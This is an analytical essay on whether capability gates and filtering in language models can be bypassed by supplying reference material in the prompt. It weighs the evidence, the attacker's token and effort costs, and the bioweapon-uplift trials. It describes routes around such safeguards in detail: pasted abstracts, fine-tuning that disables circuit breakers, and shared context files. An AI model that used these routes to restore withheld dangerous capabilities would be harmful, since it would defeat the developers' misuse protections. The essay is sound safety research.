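A model can use a pasted abstract only if it can process the text. Filtering leaves that processing intact, whereas circuit breaking, a form of further training, disrupts it. The developer adds small adapters at several layers of the network, in this case six of 32, and trains them to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on ordinary text. On text about the forbidden topic, the developer trains them to push that activity in a direction unrelated to the original, so that later layers can't use it. The researchers also tried adding latent adversarial training, in which an automated attack disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to resist.

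Filtered models with either version of circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers even when the abstract was in the prompt. This is the best evidence that a developer can reduce context substitution by changing the model itself. The two methods complement each other because filtering removes information the model would have remembered, while circuit breaking makes the model bad at using that information when the prompt supplies it.

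Using circuit breaking in a gate would hinder legitimate users. A student without the virology module who pastes in an abstract and asks for an explanation would presumably get a poor one, and a vetted laboratory can't use a model that garbles virology. Since circuit breaking works through adapters, a developer might be able to load them only for users who don't have the module, but the experiment didn't test this.

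Circuit breaking also fails if the attacker can change the weights. No model resisted fine-tuning on the filtered topics combined with open-book access, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking. This is probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breakers and the abstract then supplies the missing fact. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't run the combined attack, unless the developer also sells fine-tuning.

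### When the prompt contains only examples

In another test, the researchers put 16 benchmark questions with their correct answers into the prompt and then asked a different question. The examples showed the model what a good answer looks like but didn't include the answer to the new question.

Examples helped the filtered models much less than abstracts did. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one and were especially resistant in the stricter format. Circuit breaking resisted this test better than filtering did, and models that combined the two were robust to it.

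A separate check helps explain why the examples were a poor substitute. The researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the forbidden biology. Both models improved by about two points, the unfiltered one from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The filtered model should have caught up if it had merely been unfamiliar with such tests, but it lacked facts that practice with the format couldn't provide.

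Examples do more to restore a missing capability when it isn't factual. The researchers also tested two existing models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to examples than the unfiltered one. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can pick up a tone from a few lines, so if the researchers are right, a module for a style or an attitude would hardly be worth gating.

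Examples can also bring out knowledge that a filter missed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents that occasionally contained French phrases. This was enough for researchers to prompt it to produce some basic French. Since some specialist knowledge also gets into GRAM's general weights, a gated model may respond better to examples than a strictly filtered one.

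### Learning a system from a document

An abstract that contains the answer is the easiest kind of context to use. A Lisp manual is harder to use because the model has to learn the rules, work out which ones apply and combine them in a program that the manual doesn't contain. The best evidence on tasks like this comes from ordinary models learning material that is new to them.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built a benchmark for this purpose, CL-bench, with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language), altered real documents, or chose very recent and obscure ones. Each context contains everything the model needs, so the model never has to search. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes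 CL-bench as a measure of learning from context rather than recall.

The experts seem to have kept the answers out of the models' memory. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks when Dou and colleagues removed the contexts. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full set, the best result among ten leading models in February 2026. The ten models averaged 17.2%.

These scores are low partly because the marking is very strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 requirements, and an answer that misses one counts as a failure. If a model met each requirement independently with the same probability p, a success rate of 23.7% would mean p^16.6 = 0.237, so p would be about 0.92. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure could be quite different, but a model could fail three-quarters of the tasks while meeting most of the requirements.

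Some of the failures would hardly bother a user. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to calculate the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field. It got the angle right but failed because it hadn't justified its assumption about the field's direction or given units for the positions. Other failures are more serious. In a task based on the documentation for an imaginary fleet of delivery drones, the user asked for an urgent delivery and told the model to skip the safety checks using a command that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the required airspace request and didn't specify which drone should fly or where. Someone who had used the system for a year would be unlikely to forget these things.

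The second kind of failure seems to be common. Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something, and many did both. Of the ten models tested, the better ones ignored the context less often, but all ten misapplied it at similar rates.

Performance also depended on the kind of knowledge in the context. When the context was a set of legal or technical regulations, the model mainly had to find the right provision and apply it. Every model solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Legal advice also involves weighing evidence and deciding which principles matter, and models did worse on it, one by more than 25 percentage points. Models did worst on tasks that required working out a pattern from data or operating inside a simulation, solving 11.8% on average.

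Models also did worse with longer contexts. Most solved roughly 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with contexts above 32,000. GPT-5.1 held up best, at 16.2%. So adding more material lowers accuracy as well as increasing token costs.

CL-bench doesn't give a value for r. The 0.9% is A_off and the 23.7% is A_ctx, but there is no A_on, because nobody trained a model on the fictional legal system and gave it the same tasks. If such a model solved 60%, context would have restored 39% of the capability. If it solved only 30%, perhaps because it also forgot units and broke formatting rules, context would have restored 78%. Dou and colleagues recommend context as an alternative to fine-tuning, which is expensive and can make a model forget other things, but they don't compare the two on the same material. They also have no human scores.

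A gated model might find a Lisp manual easier than these contexts, because the manual resembles what the model already knows from other programming languages, whereas some CL-bench contexts contradict what models learned in training. It might also find the manual harder, because a real user has to find the right documents first, while experts collected everything that each CL-bench task required. The ten models are also no longer the newest. Their successors may well do better, although GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, less than its predecessor.

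### Learning from raw material

In a manual, someone who understood the subject has written down the rules, but much of a module's training data doesn't state them. A Lisp module, for example, is trained on millions of tokens of programs in which good programmers' conventions are implicit. A user could also paste programs into the context, but the model might not infer the conventions from them.

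Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this problem in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned everyday words at random to the squares of a grid, so that, for example, "city" might be two squares above "wing". The model saw only a long list of words produced by wandering from square to neighbouring square, from which it could in principle reconstruct the grid. In other versions, the words lay along a line and the model saw pairs of neighbours.

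Four open-weight models formed a kind of map of the grid. As the list got longer, their internal representations of neighbouring words generally moved closer together, and the distances between representations increasingly matched distances on the grid.

But the models were bad at using the map. In one test, they had to name a word that could come next. They did this reliably when the list was the beginning of their own answer. They struggled when the list was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, even though the internal map was just as good. In a second test, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to a new word. The best results were around 40% on the smaller grid. For rules that involved a single step, picking any neighbour from the list would have scored about a third on a grid and half on a line.

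When Lepori and colleagues then gave the models the position of every word, some open-weight models scored more than 75% on the smaller grid. The researchers also ran the rule test on four commercial models that reason step by step before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these coped with lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given the positions, both Gemini models they checked scored close to the maximum.

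The two conditions differed only in whether the model had to discover the layout or could read it. This suggests that a user who pastes in a clear manual will get much more out of a gated model than one who pastes in a stack of programs. It also means that gates are weaker for subjects with good textbooks, since the textbooks already explain what the model has trouble discovering.

I wouldn't rely too heavily on a puzzle about random words, because knowing Python helps a model with Lisp programs but not with an arbitrary grid. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and none had lost a capability through gating or filtering.

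### Facts, procedures and broad skill

The answer to how much context can restore depends on what is missing.

| What the model lacks | What the user supplies | How much context restores | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | A passage that states it | Most of it | Tested on filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* |
| A written procedure or set of rules | The manual | A useful part, with frequent errors, and less as the manual gets longer | Inferred from ordinary models learning new material, in the work of Dou and colleagues |
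| Broad skill built from millions of tokens | Whatever fits in the prompt | Probably a small part at a time | Inferred from the amount of text involved and the puzzles of Lepori and colleagues |

None of this evidence comes from a model with a module switched off. For single facts, though, the results from filtered models should carry over to gated ones, because GRAM came close to filtering in its own experiments and is meant to preserve general abilities such as reading. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were also small by current standards, and a larger model should be at least as good at finding an answer in an abstract. A gate therefore offers almost no protection for a fact in a document the user already has.

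The estimate for procedures is much less certain, because a comparison with a trained model is missing and could move it a long way in either direction. It also matters whether mistakes are easy to spot. Someone who gets a faulty Lisp program can run it, paste the error message back in and try again, so a model that is right a quarter of the time may be good enough. CL-bench doesn't measure this kind of back-and-forth.

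A gate can withhold the most when the missing capability is a broad skill. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its written answers to health questions were correct a tenth as often as without filtering, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The prompts contained no reference material, so these results don't show how much of the lost capability a textbook in context would restore.

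A textbook would probably restore only part of a missing capability, for two reasons. First, a context holds far less text than the training data. The longest context in CL-bench has 65,000 tokens, about 0.16% of the 40 million that each GRAM module was trained on, and most models already performed poorly at half that length. Second, a thorough removal may also take away some of the concepts needed to make use of the textbook. In the tiger example, the user could restore the missing concept because the model still had the concept of "striped". A model trained on almost no medical vocabulary might need definitions for many of the words in a medical paper. Rathi and Radford filtered in two ways, one that kept medical words in the training text but didn't train the model to predict them, and one that replaced the words with a placeholder. A model trained the first way might be better at reading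 a medical paper later.

The sceptic's best reply is that a user, or a model with a search tool, can look up one passage for each question instead of restoring a whole field at once. That would probably work for many exam questions, because the answers are in textbooks, so a gated model with a library might pass an exam that it would fail alone. It would work less well for a project in which the user doesn't know what to look up, as when an experiment fails for a reason that an experienced researcher would suspect at once. The share of an expert's work that involves such problems surely varies between fields, and multiple-choice tests are a poor way to measure it.

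## What does the context route cost an attacker?

An attacker who uses context to get around a gate must pay for the tokens the model reads, find and select the material, work through failed attempts, and have the expertise to recognize those failures. The cost argument in the forum reply about Roland and colleagues' work rests only on the millions of tokens that a user without the module may have to feed in. Tokens have a published price, so their cost is the easiest to check.

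### The price of the tokens

Anthropic's *Pricing* puts Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding and office tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A prompt with 200,000 tokens of reference material therefore costs

200,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $0.80

per query, and a 2,000-token answer adds four cents. A user with the module might ask the same question in 200 tokens, for less than a tenth of a cent. The gate makes the input a thousand times more expensive, so the reply is right about the direction of the effect, but the difference is only 80 cents.

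Further questions about the same material cost much less, because a developer can cache a prompt, which keeps the processed text ready for reuse. On Opus 5.5, caching text for an hour costs $8 per million tokens, and each later reading costs $0.20 per million. A hundred questions about the same 200,000 tokens would cost $80 in input without caching. With caching, and with all the questions inside the hour, they would cost

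$1.60 + 99 × $0.04 = $5.56

A GRAM module learned from far more text than this, about 40 million tokens. The table shows what one pass over that much text would cost at list prices. The price for OpenAI's flagship model comes from its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | 200,000-token prompt | One pass over 40 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, $0.50 for longer ones | $0.10 | $4, in pieces of 100,000 tokens |
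| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.80 | $160 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $1.60 | $320 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $2.00 | $400 |

Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. All of these sums are too low to stop a serious attacker, or even a keen hobbyist.

Opus 5.5 couldn't read the whole corpus at once because its context window holds only a million tokens. The $160 therefore buys forty separate readings, each covering a different part of the corpus with no memory of the others. A trained module can draw on the whole corpus for every answer. To match it, a user would have to repeat all forty readings for each question and combine the results. A hundred questions would cost $16,000, or about $1,100 with caching. The compute argument therefore has some force against an attacker who needs the whole corpus every time, but very little against one who needs a few chapters.

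These prices are for models that have no gates and are far more capable than the ones in the GRAM experiments. Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model has a limit of 1,024 tokens, so it would have to read one subject's corpus in about 39,000 pieces. Nobody sells a gated model of commercial size, so its price is a guess. But prices have been falling. Anthropic still lists the older Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens, so the 200,000-token prompt would cost $3 on that model.

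List prices also don't fully reflect the compute that long contexts use. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) measured the cost of running three open-weight models on rented hardware and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a maximum context of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. On most of its recent models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. An attacker who uses a hosted model may therefore not pay the full cost of a long context, while one who runs an open-weight model at home does.

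### What longer contexts do to accuracy

A model with a million-token window doesn't necessarily use a million tokens well. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 with 128,000 tokens and 51 with a million, and the other two models tested at a million tokens did much worse. The largest collections, of 4 million and 10 million tokens, didn't fit in any model's window, so the paper used systems that search the collection or keep a memory of it. Even those collections are much smaller than the corpus for one GRAM module.

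Performance can start to fall at shorter context lengths. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and reports a median drop of 10.4 percentage points. Most models also made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3.4% to 12.4%. An invented answer is worse for an attacker than no answer, because someone has to find out that it is wrong. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy on one benchmark when the context exceeded 16,000 tokens, and on another they made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context.

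Other tests show hardly any loss of accuracy. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly recalled every value it was asked for from a prompt containing 7,000 invented facts about drugs. These took up 97.5% of its context window, and the model failed only when there were too many facts to fit. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), researchers padded the prompt for a set of puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles. Going from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 44.2% to 42.0%, which wasn't statistically significant. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right passage among similar ones in contexts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

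Newer models are clearly better at this, but the results also depend on what fills the context. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separates the effect of length from that of content. Each prompt contained one statement to remember, such as a secret code for the river, and ended with a question about it. The rest was either neutral text or statements of the same form, some of which gave a different code for the river. With neutral text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model maintained at least 96% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements in the same positions, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

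The explanation has to do with how the model divides its attention among the tokens. If the evidence gets a score of s\* and every other item j gets a score of s_j, the evidence's share of attention is

a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(s_j))

If the evidence has an attention score of 5, a thousand irrelevant tokens that each score −5 leave it with 96% of the attention, while three rivals that also score 5 leave it with 25%. In Liu's trials, the measured share of attention predicted the model's errors much better than context length did. Liu didn't intervene on attention, so this is a correlation, and it comes from small models on one artificial task.

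Larger models have a similar weakness. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested models on tasks such as finding five consecutive words in alphabetical order within about 128,000 tokens of random words. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions, but accuracy generally fell sharply on harder versions, such as those with added sequences that were in order except for one swapped pair.

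This matters for context substitution because a specialist library contains many documents that resemble the right one but don't apply to the task. Common Lisp and Scheme are both Lisps, but Common Lisp defines functions with "defun" and Scheme uses "define". A user who pastes in both manuals to be safe gives the model conflicting syntax. A chapter on the wrong dialect could ruin the program, even though unrelated chapters might do no harm. Choosing what to include therefore takes some knowledge of the subject.

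### Finding and choosing the material

The model can do part of this work. In another experiment, Belcak and colleagues saved long documents as files and let the model search them and read selected parts. Compared with putting the full text in the prompt, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's scores on seven benchmarks by between -0.4 and +40 points, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by between 1 and 31 points. Some of the largest gains for Opus 4.5 may have come from documents that exceeded its 200,000-token context window.

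The estimated cost fell by a factor of at least 4.4, and in one case by a factor of 233. These estimates include savings from running models with shorter contexts, which a customer paying flat list prices wouldn't fully receive. The amount of text in the model's conversations mostly didn't grow in proportion to document length.

Short contexts also worked for longer projects. Belcak and colleagues made the models summarise their progress and start afresh after every action. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised Opus 4.5's scores on two software benchmarks by 0.2 and 4.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.0 and 3.3.

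These results seriously weaken the claim that an attacker must pay for millions of tokens. If a model can find the few pages it needs in a large collection of text, the size of the collection hardly affects the cost. Reading 16,000 tokens once with Opus 5.5 costs about six cents.

But the benchmarks supplied a question and a collection of documents that the researchers had already assembled. An attacker has to obtain the documents and know what to ask. The model also needs to know what to search for, and it may have lost that knowledge along with the module. For example, a Lisp programmer who wants code that writes other code would look up "macros". A model that had never seen Lisp might know the word from other languages, but a more specialised subject could have terms that no related field uses. No experiment has tested whether gated models search worse.

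Searching gets harder as a task grows, even for models that have all their knowledge. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that on long searches, four leading models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents in increasingly large working environments, most models exceeded 70% accuracy when the environment's description took 8,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew.

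A person can do the selecting instead, but that costs much more than the tokens. Experts spent about 20 hours on each *CL-bench* context. At an assumed $50 an hour, that time would cost $1,000, enough for Opus 5.5 to read a 200,000-token prompt 1,250 times. The comparison is loose because those experts also invented material and wrote test questions, but an hour of skilled work costs more than most of the token bills above.

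### The cost of failed attempts

A gated model with the right documents will still fail some of the time. Let c be the cost of one attempt and p its chance of success, and suppose that attempts are independent. The user pays c, and with probability 1 − p is back at the beginning, so the expected total cost E satisfies

E = c + (1 − p)E

which gives E = c/p. At the best model's 23.7% success rate on *CL-bench*, and with attempts that cost $0.80 each, the expected cost of a success is $3.38.

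So a high failure rate hardly matters if an attempt uses only tokens. But c also includes the time and materials needed to find out whether the attempt worked. Running a Lisp program takes seconds. If the model's answer is a recipe for concrete, the standard strength test comes 28 days after mixing, so each failed attempt takes about a month and uses up the materials.

Failures become much more expensive when a task has many steps and all of them have to go right. Suppose a model with its module on gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and that with the module off and a manual in the prompt it manages 60%. (Both rates are invented.) The chance of getting all ten right is

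0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% with the module, and 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% without it

A user who can only check the final result needs about 3 attempts at the whole task in the first case and 165 in the second. Testing concrete one batch at a time would take 80 days in the first case and nearly 13 years in the second. Testing several batches at once would save time, but the user would still have to make and pay for them all.

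The picture changes if the user can check each step and repeat only the ones that fail. The expected number of step attempts is then 10/0.9, or about 11, with the module, and 10/0.6, or about 17, without it. In general, for n steps with a success rate of q each and a reliable check after every k steps,

expected step attempts = n / q^k

The total depends heavily on k, the number of steps between checks:

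| When the user can check the work | Expected step attempts at 90% per step | Expected step attempts at 60% per step | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after step 10 | 29 | 1,654 | 58 times |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 17 | 129 | 7.6 times |
| After every step | 11 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The same drop in reliability can therefore make a task take 58 times as much effort or only 1.5 times as much. The argument that a gate protects by raising the failure rate holds only if the attacker can't check intermediate steps.

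Agents that work on their own face the same problem. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how one wrong action limits what an agent can do later, and how small errors can end a whole run when the agent doesn't check its steps and undo the bad ones. Programming offers more ways to check and undo steps than most fields, because a computer can compile code, run tests and restore an earlier version. A capable attacker would therefore probably lose little to failed attempts if the gate covered a programming skill, but could lose a lot if it covered a skill in which mistakes stay hidden until the end.

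### Who can recognise a failure?

The calculation so far assumes that a check is either perfect or impossible. In practice, people catch some mistakes and miss others, depending on what they know. Let v be the share of wrong steps that a user notices and repeats, and assume that the user never rejects a correct one. The chance that an accepted step is correct is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − v))

With the module on (q = 0.9), a user who catches 80% of the errors ends up with ten correct steps about 80% of the time. With it off (q = 0.6), the same user does so about 29% of the time.

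Switching off the module may also reduce v. A user who isn't an expert can ask the model to check its own work, but without the module it lacks some of the knowledge needed to do that. If v also falls from 80% to 50%, the chance of ten correct steps drops to about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a gate could hinder a novice through both worse answers and worse checking.

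An expert loses much less by relying on context. An experienced Lisp programmer can see that a function is wrong before running it, and would know which page of the manual to paste in to fix it. But that programmer probably needed the module less anyway. The context route is hardest for novices, who have the most to gain from a model that already knows the subject.

### When repeated attempts share the same error

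The formula c/p also assumes that each attempt has the same, independent chance of success. If the model fails because its material lacks a fact or states it wrongly, it may fail the same way again. With a 60% success rate, five attempts will solve 99% of the tasks if every task has a 60% chance on each attempt, but only 60% if the model always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others.

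Real models fall in between. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program operates without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have solved 96%. Neither reported figure comes from a gated model, but there is little reason to expect missing knowledge to make errors more random.

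Per-step averages can mislead in the same way. *LEAD* (2026), a study of puzzles that require long sequences of simple steps, reports that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. Suppose a model always gets nine steps of a task right and always gets the tenth wrong. Its average is 90% per step. If the errors were evenly spread, it would have a 35% chance of finishing, but it never finishes. The user can find the failed step by checking, but repeating it doesn't help. They need different material, a different model or someone who knows the answer.

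Some repeated errors are easier to avoid. A model can be misled by its own earlier mistakes when they are still in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs on three AI agent benchmarks by hand and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures fit this pattern, although it cautions that judging individual steps was subjective. Starting a new conversation removes the old mistakes, and the model then only has to read the manual again.

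### Costs that an attacker pays only once

Some of these costs recur with every question, and others don't. Once a person has found the right chapters, removed the contradictory ones and added some worked examples, the result is a file, and anyone can paste that file into a new session. If assembling it costs A, N people share it, and each of them asks m questions that cost c per attempt and succeed with probability p, the expected cost per person is

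A/N + m × c/p

Ignoring failures, a single user pays about $1,006 for the $1,000 context described earlier and a hundred questions, which cost $5.56 in total at the cached price. If a thousand people share the file, the cost is $6.56 each. Selecting the material is probably the largest cost for someone who acts alone and has no physical tests to run, and sharing the file almost eliminates that cost.

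Sharing can also reduce the effort lost to failure. If one user discovers that step seven always goes wrong, a corrected file raises q for everyone who uses it afterwards. A list of what each intermediate result should look like raises v, because it lets a novice make checks that would otherwise need an expert. The shared file may become more useful than the manuals it was drawn from, because it includes what users learned from failed attempts.

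Each user still has to pay for the reading, which costs cents, and do the testing, which can't be copied. Someone following a shared recipe for concrete, for example, still has to wait 28 days to test its strength. A shared file also covers only the tasks its makers had in mind, so replacing a whole module would take many files. Covering 40 million tokens with files of 200,000 tokens each would take 200 files and $200,000 of work at the rate assumed above. A group might well pay that, but someone who can change a model's weights could instead spend money once on fine-tuning data.

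Wide sharing also has drawbacks for attackers. The developer of a hosted model may learn to recognise a file that thousands of people paste in. A novice who downloads such a file from a stranger has no good way to tell whether it is correct. If it contains a mistake, everyone who relies on it will fail at the same step, and checking it with the gated model may not reveal the mistake.

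## When does a barrier that can be bypassed still reduce harm?

Making something more expensive prevents harm only if some people give up because of the extra cost. Sceptics think that a load-time gate would make almost nobody give up. Their argument has four premises:

1. With the right context, the gated model regains the capability, at least well enough for the task.
2. Attackers can get the material that has to go into the context.
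3. For the attackers who matter, the extra cost is small.
4. No other safeguard catches or slows down people who take this detour.

If all four are true, the gate prevents almost no harm, but if any one is false, it may still prevent some. For example, material that is easy to get is no use if the model can't work from it, and an easy bypass may still fail if the developer notices people using it.

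The premises must also all hold for the same attacker attempting the same task. The best evidence for the first premise concerns single facts that a passage states outright. The third is most plausible for experts, who can choose the right passage and recognise a wrong answer. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest for an expert who needs one fact, but that person hardly needs the model. For a novice with a long project, the first and third premises are both doubtful, even if the textbooks are easy to download.

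But disproving a premise doesn't prove that the gate works. If another company offers the same capability without a gate, attackers can use that instead of trying to bypass the gate through context. And even if a gate prevents some harm, its drawbacks may outweigh that benefit.

### Three routes and a budget

A simple model helps to separate these questions. Suppose an attacker can choose between three routes, each with a total cost in money, time and risk:

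- J is the cost of extracting the capability from an ungated model, usually by getting past its refusals.
- X is the cost of context substitution, including the search for material and the failed attempts.
- O is the cost of the outside option, the cheapest way to the same end that doesn't use the gated model. It could be another model, a textbook or a hired expert.

Without the gate, the attacker pays the lowest of J, X and O. The gate removes J, which leaves the lower of X and O. If B is the most that an attacker is willing and able to pay, the gate stops exactly those attackers for whom

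J ≤ B < min(X, O)

The gate stops only attackers whose budget falls between J and the lower of X and O. Those with a smaller budget would have failed anyway, and those with a larger one switch to another route. If J is at least as high as either X or O, the gate stops nobody.

For example, suppose players of an online game with Lisp scripts want an AI model to write cheats for them, and 1,000/h players are willing to spend at least h hours on this. Without the gate, they only have to get past the model's refusals, which takes 2 hours, so 500 players cheat. With the gate, the fastest method is working from a pasted manual, which takes 10 hours, compared with 25 for learning to write the cheat from online tutorials. The gate therefore reduces the number of cheaters to 100.

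The table shows what happens to this result when X and O change, with J fixed at 2 hours. All the numbers are invented.

| X (hours) | O (hours) | Cheats without the gate | Cheats with the gate | Cheats prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 25 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 25 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 500 | 40 | 460 |
| 10 | 4 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 10 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

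The benefit disappears if the time needed for either the context route or the tutorials falls to 2 hours. Lengthening the context route from 10 hours to 50 prevents only 60 more cheats, because players turn to the tutorials, which take 25 hours, once the context route takes longer than that. A developer therefore gains nothing by making context substitution take more than 25 hours.

The 100 players who still cheat are the most determined. If every cheater does the same damage, the gate reduces the damage by 80%, but if the most determined players do most of it, the reduction is much smaller. One of them might also publish a working cheat, and then O drops to a few minutes for everybody. Gates should therefore work better against harms that each attacker has to produce themselves than against harms that people can copy, such as finished malware.

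### The case for partial barriers

Google DeepMind defends partial barriers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. One measure in the plan is capability suppression, which means changing a model so that it can't respond to certain queries. Ideally, restoring a suppressed capability would be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. But DeepMind argues that just making restoration harder still reduces risk, particularly for closed models. It acknowledges a dispute over whether current unlearning methods remove knowledge from the weights, but expects them to be useful on closed models anyway.

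DeepMind's overall aim for misuse is to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors. The budget model describes a barrier that is unappealing to bypass but not impossible. DeepMind is right if some attackers have budgets between J and the lower of the other two costs, but it doesn't estimate how many do.

Models' refusals seem easy to get past, which is one reason to think a gate could deter some people whom refusals don't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments to solve difficult biology problems on a computer. Some could use several leading models, and others had only the internet. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This finding is self-reported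 and concerns models from 2025, which might have resisted an openly dangerous request more than they did these test questions. Still, if novices can get past refusals with so little effort, a gate has plenty of room to increase the effort required.

### If the attacker can search, what does the model add?

As *Deep Ignorance* pointed out about models with search tools, a person who can search for the material may gain little from the model. In the budget model, this means O is close to X.

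This weakens both the threat and the case for the gate. Defenders of gates could use the point to play down context substitution, but a low O means the attacker could have managed without any model, so removing the module takes away little that they needed.

How much the gate helps depends on the task. Someone who wants the name of the Lisp function that reverses a list can find it in a tutorial, so it hardly matters whether the model knows it. Someone else may have a dense manual that they can't follow but the gated model can. In that case O is high and X is low, and the model helps them despite the gate. A third person may need a large program that takes years of practice to write. If neither they nor the gated model can write it from the manual, O and X are both high, and the gate works.

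Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that search is a poor substitute for a model on hard questions. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

In one of the harder tasks, the researchers gave the novices the published paper on which the task was based. They expected this to reduce how much the models could help, because everyone would start with the most important source. The *Deep Ignorance* remark follows the same reasoning. But all the models in the study had their full knowledge, so the results show a gap between J and O and leave X unknown.

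### The gate can't prevent more harm than the model adds

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the AI than with the other means available to them. It puts an upper limit on what a gate can do. Suppose that a share s_J of attackers succeed with the ungated model and a share s_O succeed with the outside option. For a fixed number of attempts, even a gate that nobody can bypass prevents at most

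number of attempts × (s_J − s_O) × harm per success

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, is the best test of this difference in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is a fairly direct comparison between an ungated model and the outside option.

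Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Taken at face value, these results mean a perfect gate would not have reduced completions.

However, the trial was too small to support that conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of participants to finish without models and 40% with them, but far fewer did. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

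That estimate gives a rough upper limit on what the gate could prevent. If models multiply the success rate by r, the share of successes that depend on them is 1 − 1/r. With r = 1.42, a perfect gate would prevent 30% of the successes among people who use models. Across the interval, that share ranges from 0% to 62%. A gate that people can partly bypass would prevent a smaller share than a perfect one.

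Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant in the full group. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

### Why the laboratory result may not last

The large effect on computer-based problems and the small one in the laboratory could mean that the hard part of biology is manual skill, which no chatbot can supply. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. If that explanation is right, gates on biological knowledge protect against a fairly small danger.

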